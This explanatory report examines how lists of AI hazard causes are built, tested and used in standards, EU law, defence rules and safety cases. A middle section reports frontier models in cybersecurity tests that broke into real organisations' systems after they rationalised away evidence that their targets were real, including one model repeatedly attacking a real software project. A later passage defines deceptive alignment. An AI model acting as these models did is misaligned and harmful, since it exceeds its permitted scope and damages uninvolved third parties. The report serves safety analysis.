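The study is good evidence that six broad mechanisms can describe most reported incidents. It is much weaker evidence about cause lists, because "AI failure" covers everything from drift to a badly chosen proxy. It does include a real example of a weakness in Schnitzer and colleagues' list. Chicago's police installed a system to detect gunfire by sound, which led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. Hoffmann classifies this as integration harm. Someone using the list would probably have missed this harm, for the same reason that they would miss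 the harm from the video service that keeps teenagers scrolling.

Another study, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), compared incidents with the risks that developers and researchers write about. The researchers collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A model card describes a model's uses and limitations. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those still had the template's default text. About 2% of all the cards contained any real statement of risk. GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from these cards, most of them copied from other cards. Removing duplicates left a catalogue of 2,863 risks.

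They then compared the 37,401 mentions with 967 risks in the repository of Slattery and colleagues and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and about technical failures and limitations (37%). These categories made up 27% and 24% of incidents. The other five categories were:

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
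|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

A list based on developers' and researchers' work could cover misuse and misinformation, even though Rao and colleagues reasonably conclude that both groups overlook these risks. Developers mentioned misuse roughly 1,500 times (4% of 37,401), and a list needs only one good entry on it, though that entry has to be specific. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, political deception or nothing harmful.

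The comparison also doesn't test prediction, because many of the incidents happened before the developers wrote their cards, and the incidents usually involved other models. To test prediction, researchers could check, for each incident, whether the card that the model's developer had already published named the risk.

### Unreported incidents and coders who disagree

Both studies depend on what journalists report. Hoffmann warns that the database contains too many dramatic cases and too few unspectacular ones, such as integration harm. Suppose misuse and integration harm each occur 1,000 times, and journalists report 10% of the misuse but 1% of the integration harm. The database then contains 100 cases of misuse and 10 of integration harm, so misuse looks ten times as common. Harms that build up slowly, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, may never appear as incidents.

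A Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness. It gives the chance that the next *reported* incident has a new cause, so causes that journalists can't see don't affect it.

The results also depend on the people, or *coders*, who assign incidents to categories. A crash in a partly self-driving car, for example, might be a technical failure, a failure of oversight or both. Hoffmann does not report how often a second coder would have made the same choice. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o as their coder. Its choices matched people's on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and on 83% of the risks in the repository. Those checks used short statements of risk, whereas an incident report may describe several failures at once.

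The researchers also had GPT-4o classify each item three times and kept the categories it chose at least twice. This reduces random variation, but GPT-4o will probably repeat any error that comes from misinterpreting a category.

High agreement can also be misleading when nearly everything fits the list. Suppose two coders each decide that 90 of 100 incidents fit and 10 don't, and they agree on 86. If they had sorted the incidents at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure, gives credit only for agreement beyond chance:

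κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.22 is poor. In this example, the coders agree on only 3 of the 17 incidents that at least one of them thought didn't fit. Those 17 incidents matter most for finding out what the list lacks.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. The incidents are useful for testing older lists, because nobody could have written those lists to fit these incidents.

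Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes security exercises in which a model had to find hidden data on a fictional network. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and they set no limits on where the model could look. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment, had left a connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-in. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

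In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September, it revised this view, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that its targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the open connection and the models' behaviour were both causes.

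Google's case was similar. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular was running. Someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open, and the fictional target had the same name as a real business. Google said that the model stopped each time it recognised a real company and had "acted appropriately", which outside observers disputed. Irregular told Google about the incident in late July, but Google did not disclose it until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it in September.

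The cause of Meta's incident is less certain. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the incident also involved a test run by Irregular, and that Meta denied its model had escaped from a secure environment. Irregular said that the problem in Google's test had also affected other AI companies. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that an open connection caused Meta's incident too.

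By contrast, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown flaw in an isolated environment, according to Anthropic. A check for open connections would not have been enough in that case.

Later findings make the models' behaviour look more important. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes reviews that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute published on 23 October. In a separate test in July, Mythos 5 had tried and failed to attack a real software project. When Anthropic re-ran the test from one point in the record, the model launched the attack in 83% of re-runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

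METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report on the company's research is separate from that investigation. Much of the account above therefore still comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic's searches allow a small capture–recapture estimate of the total number of incidents. The July search found three. Staff found a fourth in August while preparing records for METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts. This wider search found the same four and nothing else as serious. Multiplying the two searches' counts and dividing by the number of incidents found in both gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, so there is no sign of a fifth. However, staff already knew about all four when they designed the wider search, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts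 that the first stage picked out. If Claude tends to misread a certain kind of incident, a larger search with Claude won't find it.

### Back-testing the 2023 list

A *back-test* applies an old list to later events. None of the 24 entries that Schnitzer and colleagues published in 2023 mentions a test environment, so on a strict reading the list scores zero. On a more generous reading, several entries might have led someone to a useful question:

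| Entry | Possible question | Would it have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inadequate statement of operating conditions | Which systems may the model use, and can it reach any others? | It would have exposed the missing limits on targets, but the open connection only if someone tested it. |
| 2. Inappropriate degree of automation | Who is watching, and can they stop a run? | It would have exposed the lack of live monitoring, but not the connection. |
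| 19. Unreliability in corner cases | What does the model do when the evidence is ambiguous? | Possibly, if someone had built a test with mixed signals. |
| 22. Operational data issues | How does the model behave with real inputs? | Probably not, because the team believed there were none. |

Entry 1 comes closest, but it concerns whether a team has described the operating conditions properly. Anthropic had described them, but wrongly stated in its instructions that there was no internet access. A reviewer could have found the description clear and moved on.

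Entry 2 would have been worth following up, since the runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the logs in real time could have revealed the problem sooner. Filtering the list by stage just before a test would have kept entries 1 and 2 but removed entry 19.

All of these questions depend on the team applying the list to the test itself. Most teams would instead apply it to the product they were testing, and consider the conditions in which future customers would use it. They could easily forget that a test can also be a hazard, because they think of it as a way to find hazards.

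Even an entry that named the right cause might not have been enough to predict the incidents. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models. It still did not anticipate the incidents because its pre-release tests had never covered the circumstances that made these tendencies dangerous: a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems.

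The generous reading is unreliable because anyone who knows that a connection was open will see a warning about connections in entry 1. A fairer experiment would give engineers who haven't heard of these incidents the plans for ten tests, only one of which has an unverified connection. Half of the engineers would also get the list. If 12 of 20 engineers with the list asked whether anyone had checked the connection, and 11 of 20 without it did too, the list would have helped little, if at all.

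These cases became famous because they were surprising, so they are a harder test of an old list than a random sample would be. Several also came from the same supplier's fault, so counting them as separate failures of the list would exaggerate how much it missed.

### Keeping a list up to date

Maintainers should consider a new entry when an incident or near miss has a known cause and no existing entry would have led a team to check for it. They should also review the list when a new technique comes into wide use, even if it hasn't yet caused harm. For example, the spread of agents with internet access was a good reason to review a list from 2023.

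One incident is enough to propose an entry, but the cause should be able to arise elsewhere. A test that reaches the real world passes this condition. A bank might test a trading program on what it thinks is a simulated market and place real orders, or a carmaker might test a driverless car on a track with an open gate. The new entry could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
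| Cause | The system can affect people or property outside the test. |
| Question | Can it reach anything that is not on a written list of permitted targets? |
| Evidence | Attempts to reach outside systems from within the test, by someone who did not build it |
| When to check | Before each series of tests, and after any change to the environment |
| Who acts | The supplier closes the connection, and the company that ordered the test verifies this. |

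This entry would not have caught a model that breaks out through an unknown flaw. Catching one requires a separate check, such as live monitoring by someone who can stop the test.

Retiring an entry takes more care than adding one. A cause may have disappeared from incident records because nobody uses the technique any more, because everyone now checks for the problem, or because the cause is rare. If everyone now checks for it, removing the entry could bring the problem back. If the cause accounts for 3% of incidents, it has about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A maintainer can safely retire an entry when the technique is obsolete or when another entry leads to the same check and the same repair. The maintainer should archive the old wording with the date and reason for its removal, so that later researchers can back-test the list as it was at the time.

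Incidents that fit no entry need their own category, or coders will force them into the nearest one and the list will seem more complete than it is. It helps to separate incidents with an *unknown cause*, which need more information, from those with a *known cause that is not on the list*, since only these show a gap. The record should include the system, the setting, what the team expected, what happened, how investigators established the cause, and which version of the list the coder used.

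Maintainers should also link incidents that share a supplier or base model. Otherwise, if three companies report a fault caused by one supplier's mistake, its cause is counted three times instead of once, which lowers the Good–Turing estimate.

Finally, each record needs a review date, because the accepted cause may change. A coder who filed Anthropic's incidents in July would have recorded a configuration mistake. By September, the coder would have had to add a separate entry for the models' recklessness, which needs a different repair.

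## Cause lists in standards, law and safety cases

Few standards or laws require a company to use a particular list of causes of AI hazards. Most require a search for hazards and offer a list to help with it, so a company that has to satisfy a regulator, customer or auditor needs to know which parts of a document are binding. Standards bodies call text *normative* if a company has to follow it to claim compliance with the standard, and *informative* if it only explains or gives examples. A standard is usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

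### Machinery

A designer who follows ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, first defines the machine's limits, including who will use it and how they might foreseeably misuse it. The designer then looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from transport to scrapping, and reduces the risks through design, guards and instructions, in that order. An annex to the 2010 edition gives examples of hazards in ten groups, such as mechanical, electrical, thermal and ergonomic. The annex is informative, which means it isn't mandatory. The designer has to show a systematic search and an adequate reduction of the risks it found, but doesn't have to address every example in the annex.

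European law is stricter. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a new Machinery Regulation will replace the older directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation's third annex contains binding health and safety requirements, such as protection against moving parts. Each requirement applies only if the machine has the corresponding hazard. The manufacturer's technical file must list the requirements that apply and describe the protective measures for each. Similarly, Schnitzer and colleagues ask AI developers to filter a list and then record what they did about each remaining entry.

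The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise after sale as a machine's behaviour evolves in the way they intended. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act's technical requirements. The European Commission must instead reflect those requirements in machinery law by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

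Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot arm with a camera that detects people. The arm has to meet general machinery requirements from January 2027, perhaps long before any AI-specific requirements exist. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the manufacturer can use standards written for the AI Act to gain a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities then start by assuming that the product meets the legal requirements those standards cover, so a voluntary standard can have considerable legal effect.

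### Risk sources in AI standards

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives general guidance on managing AI risks, based on the same ISO 31000 process that Schnitzer and colleagues adapted. Its Annex B groups risk sources under seven headings: a complex environment, lack of transparency, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle and the maturity of the technology. The annex is informative and the document is guidance, so a company doesn't have to provide evidence for any particular entry. The headings are also broad. Wrong labels, leakage and data poisoning could all go under "machine learning", so a team would need a more detailed list to know what to check.

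Medical device companies have firmer duties under ISO 14971, the risk management standard that regulators in many countries rely on. They must identify known and foreseeable hazards in both normal use and fault conditions, then work out the sequences of events that could expose a patient to each one. If a risk needs a control, they must verify that the control is in place and works. AAMI 34971 (2023), a guide to applying this standard to machine learning, adds no new requirements but draws attention to causes such as poor data management, bias, too much trust in the device and models that keep learning.

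An entry in the guide can still lead to mandatory work. Suppose the developers of an X-ray program read about unrepresentative data and realise that all their images came from one make of scanner. The program might miss a tumour on an image from another make. Once they have identified this hazard, ISO 14971 requires them to assess it. If they make the program reject images from untested scanners, they also have to check that it does so and that doctors don't find a way round the restriction. The standard also requires a final review of whether the company has dealt with the risks from every *identified* hazardous situation, so a company that never thought about scanners could pass.

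*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. The IET, a British engineering institution, points out in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically. Developers build AI components by methods very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend. The IET concludes that these components will need alternative safety arguments, and organises the subject into ten "pillars", including data, human factors and maintenance. It warns that following its guidance alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

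ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses the same problem by dividing AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods that developers can identify. For Class III, nobody has identified adequate methods. The document also discusses risk factors such as the degree of automation, changing environments and hostile inputs. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, consists of technical specifications, which can contain requirements for companies that claim to follow them.

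ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, already has requirements of this kind. A company that claims to follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, analyse errors and their causes, and support an argument for safety with evidence. For the pedestrian detector, the company would have to use the car's speed and braking distance to work out how far away the detector must find a person at night. Deriving such requirements is difficult, and *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) reports that little work has systematically derived safety requirements for learned components or traced them back to the wider system.

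| Document | Status | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100, hazard annex | informative | a systematic search, but no answer for each line |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | binding law from January 2027 | protective measures for each requirement that applies |
| ISO/IEC 23894, Annex B | informative | nothing for a particular entry |
| AAMI 34971 | guide to a standard with requirements | for each hazard found, an ISO 14971 assessment and any necessary control |
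| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | informative | nothing for a particular entry |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary, with requirements | traceable safety requirements, analysis and a safety argument |

### Article 9 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures to address them. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand.

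Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't list causes, but later articles name several. Article 10 covers data that is unrepresentative, inaccurate, incomplete or biased. Article 14 covers automation bias. Article 15 covers data poisoning, inputs designed to mislead a model, and feedback loops, in which a system learns from its earlier outputs. These articles are binding, so a provider can't ignore a cause merely because its team didn't think of it.

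The words "known and reasonably foreseeable" may also give outside lists some legal force, because once a cause appears in a widely used catalogue, a provider will probably find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider can't do much about an insurer that charges extra for in-person appointments, so that cause could fall outside the article even if it were widely known.

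The Omnibus postponed these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, explains that the technical standards were not ready and that companies widely considered the original date unworkable. The new dates depend on the type of system, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out:

| Example | When the high-risk rules apply |
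|---|---|
| A program that sorts job applications | 2 December 2027 |
| An X-ray program that counts as high-risk under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| A safety system in a factory machine | through machinery rules that must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| A pedestrian detector in a car | not directly, but future vehicle rules must take the requirements into account |

A provider first has to establish whether its system is high-risk, which for products often depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that term because the old definition risked including too many systems. Software meant only for convenience, performance or efficiency doesn't have a safety function, but according to A&O Shearman it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that predicts wear in a cabin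 fan might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, while the same model for brake pads would not. So the provider has to think about the consequences of failure before the law requires a full hazard search.

By August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit for products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection. This could again change the amount of work for a medical device company, which may then be able to rely on more of what it does under device law.

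### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Separate duties under the Act have applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help them comply. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which could create *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harm across the EU.

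The Code combines a list of sources with scenarios, in roughly this order:

1. The company lists risks that its model could create, drawing on general research and on what it knows about this model and similar ones. Four risks are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It considers the sources of each risk. These include *capabilities* (what the model can do), *propensities* (what it tends to do) and affordances, such as its tools and access.
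3. It writes scenarios for every systemic risk it has identified. The company decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.
4. It uses the scenarios to model the risk, tests the model, and compares the estimated risk with criteria for what it will accept.

Unlike a list of faults, this list includes sources of risk that are also useful. The ability to write good computer code, for example, is a source of cyber risk, but many customers pay for it. The Code therefore doesn't require a company to remove every source. The company has to work out how the sources could combine to cause serious harm, then show that the resulting risk is acceptable.

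The combination mattered in the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, which involved a capability (hacking), a propensity (explaining away evidence) and an affordance (the open connection). An analyst who checked these sources separately might have accepted each one, since hacking was the purpose of the test and internet access is ordinary in many other settings. A scenario with all three would have shown the danger. But a scenario writer who trusted the statement that the test was isolated would have left out the connection, so the list of affordances would have been useful too.

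Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a similar combination for general-purpose systems. Signatories to the Code commit to writing scenarios, but a company could claim to have met this commitment by writing three vague ones. The commitment's effect will depend on whether the EU's AI Office challenges weak scenarios.

### MIL-STD-882 and AI

The US Department of Defense has been trying for years to add AI to its system safety standard, but by mid-2026 it had not published a revision that did so. The current version in June 2026 was *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (Department of Defense, 2023). That change dealt with harm to civilians, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a set of slides from two Pentagon officials. A safety supplement for an Air Force test centre, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), still cited 882E in May 2026.

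The gap is well known inside the department. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a draft of the next version, 882F, which an Air Force command wrote in January 2021. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and explained that software hazard analysis had assumed deterministic software. The draft included AI in the process for checking software, but the command had not finished the method for rating how critical an AI component is.

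By October 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in 882E, and officials had still not decided whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. DeLuca and Vega expected that if officials kept it, the Air Force would publish 882F in stages and then plan an 882G. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel's slides from the Army's aviation and missile safety office, listed AI among the topics for 882F.

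Contractors still have to look for hazards in AI systems, because 882E covers software in general. They rate software by how much control it has and how severe the resulting harm could be, and higher ratings require more checks. Software that could kill someone with no one able to intervene gets the most thorough checks, including an analysis of its code. That analysis reveals much less about a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that an engineer can't usefully read.

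Even the preliminary hazard list (Task 201) isn't always compulsory. If a contract requires 882E without naming any tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory, so the contractor must identify hazards but doesn't have to produce the list. A buyer who wants a separate hazard list that includes AI causes should write that into the contract.

In the meantime, safety staff have unofficial lists. Green reproduces Johnson's causal factors, which range from wrong labels to operators who trust the system too much. Mutuel identifies seven areas of concern across an AI system's life, such as whether the training and testing models are independent and how far developers may prune a network (remove parts of it to make it smaller). The Army office has begun to update its software safety regulation and also uses STPA, which looks for unsafe decisions and commands. When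 analysts applied STPA to a planned group of military aircraft and drones, they found missing interfaces between systems. Mutuel considers the method useful but not a complete solution.

### From a list to a safety case

A safety case is an argument, based on the results of a hazard search, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and references to evidence at the bottom.

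A short argument for the pedestrian detector might go like this:

1. The team identified eight causes that could lead the car to hit a pedestrian.
2. For each cause, a test or review shows that the control works. For example, the detector now meets its limit on night images.
3. Therefore, every identified cause is under control.
4. **The identification was adequate: no other cause, and no combination of causes, adds enough risk to matter. (This step needs separate support.)**
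5. Therefore, every important cause is under control.
6. The remaining risk is below the limit that the company and the regulator accept.
7. Therefore, the car is acceptably safe for the stated use.

Evidence for step 2 doesn't support step 4, however good it is. Suppose the limit is one collision per million crossings, and the team has shown that each of the eight causes now adds at most 0.1. The total risk is

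R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈ + u ≤ 0.8 + u

where u is the risk from causes and combinations that nobody identified. The car meets its limit for certain only if u is at most 0.2. The team could halve the risk from every listed cause and still know nothing more about u.

The team can support step 4 by showing how it searched, for example by recording which lists it used, who took part, and what a second team found independently. Scenario methods and the hazard contribution modes of Smith and colleagues can reveal omissions, and capture–recapture can roughly estimate the minimum number of missing causes. None of this measures u, because a single missing cause could be trivial or deadly.

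Testing the whole car can put an upper limit on the total risk without a complete list of causes. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of completing N crossings without a collision is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Three million test crossings without a collision would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than about one per million. The calculation assumes that the test crossings resemble those in real use, so the team still has to know which conditions matter. If the test cars never drove at night, for example, the limit would not apply to night driving.

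### Hazard identification in frontier AI safety cases

Companies that build *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose ones, can't use that kind of test for catastrophes, so they have to rely more on argument. Several now include safety cases in their policies. Feakins and colleagues compared published proposals for these cases with practice in older industries and found the proposals' hazard identification weak.

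One problem is deciding which hazards to look for. A proposal by Clymer and colleagues defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while Buhl and colleagues consider a broader range of hazards. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's badly specified goal counts as a hazard if it could cause serious psychological harm but not thousands of deaths. They say it is currently unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify, and who should decide.

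Two safety cases could reach the same conclusion about different dangers. One developer might show that its model can't help build weapons, while another might examine whether people become dependent on its model. Both could call their models acceptably safe, which would mislead a reader who compared only the conclusions.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise many of the proposals for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. The evidence is often that tests did not reveal a dangerous ability. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. A cause such as hazardous material in the training data is easiest to deal with before training. Once the model is finished, the developer may have to rely on refusals and filters.

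In their own example, the top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this claim by examining two hazardous events. One is the model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

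This is a better account of how controls accumulate over a system's life, but step 4 is as necessary here as it is for the car. Controlling two events establishes the top claim only if no third event could be catastrophic. The short list is understandable in an example meant to illustrate a method, but a real safety case would have to defend its list of events as carefully as its controls.

The critique makes a persuasive case that the written arguments have gaps, but it doesn't show that developers who follow its advice would find more hazards, because Feakins and colleagues did not compare the two approaches on a real model. They acknowledge that the tests behind the existing proposals are rigorous. Those tests can be good evidence about the dangers developers have chosen to examine.

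### Comparable audits or a ceiling on the search

If every developer had to use the same list, an auditor could ask two suppliers of X-ray programs how many images came from each scanner and compare the answers. The auditor would also notice if one supplier had left out an entry. Without a shared list, a careful company that reports 30 hazards can look more dangerous than a careless one that reports five.

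The delay to the AI Act is some evidence that companies want a shared reference. The European Union said the burden was heavier than it had expected because the standards and the national arrangements for enforcing the law were late. A flexible standard can leave engineers with a similar difficulty. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (LaRue and Ruiz, 2025) proposes borrowing safety measures from the car industry because the military standard defines so little about how to reduce risk at each level. Both cases show demand for more specific rules, but not that audits based on such rules find more hazards.

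The opposing worry is that developers will stop looking when they reach the end of the list. A presumption of conformity makes stopping more tempting, since a company that has followed the standard has less legal reason to search further. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting. They warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. They still want industry standards for particular hazards and safety levels, but they object to treating a standard argument as sufficient.

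There is evidence of paper safety outside AI. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of flying. The contractor had left 40% of the hazards in the case open and another 30% unclassified. The failure came from poor work and weak scrutiny, so it doesn't show that a shared list would have narrowed the search.

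The model cards that Rao and colleagues collected are closer to the subject. Most developers who kept the standard heading on risks left the template's default text under it, though nobody was auditing the cards. If an auditor had rejected empty sections, developers might have written better answers, or they might only have written longer ones.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of engineers the same system and the same list. They would tell one group that an audit would check only the listed causes, and the other that the auditor would also ask about anything else they had found. If the first group found fewer unlisted hazards, the list would be limiting their search. Regulators can use the second kind of audit without waiting for that result. They can require an answer for every relevant entry, so that companies can still be compared, and also ask each company how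 it searched beyond the list and what it found.
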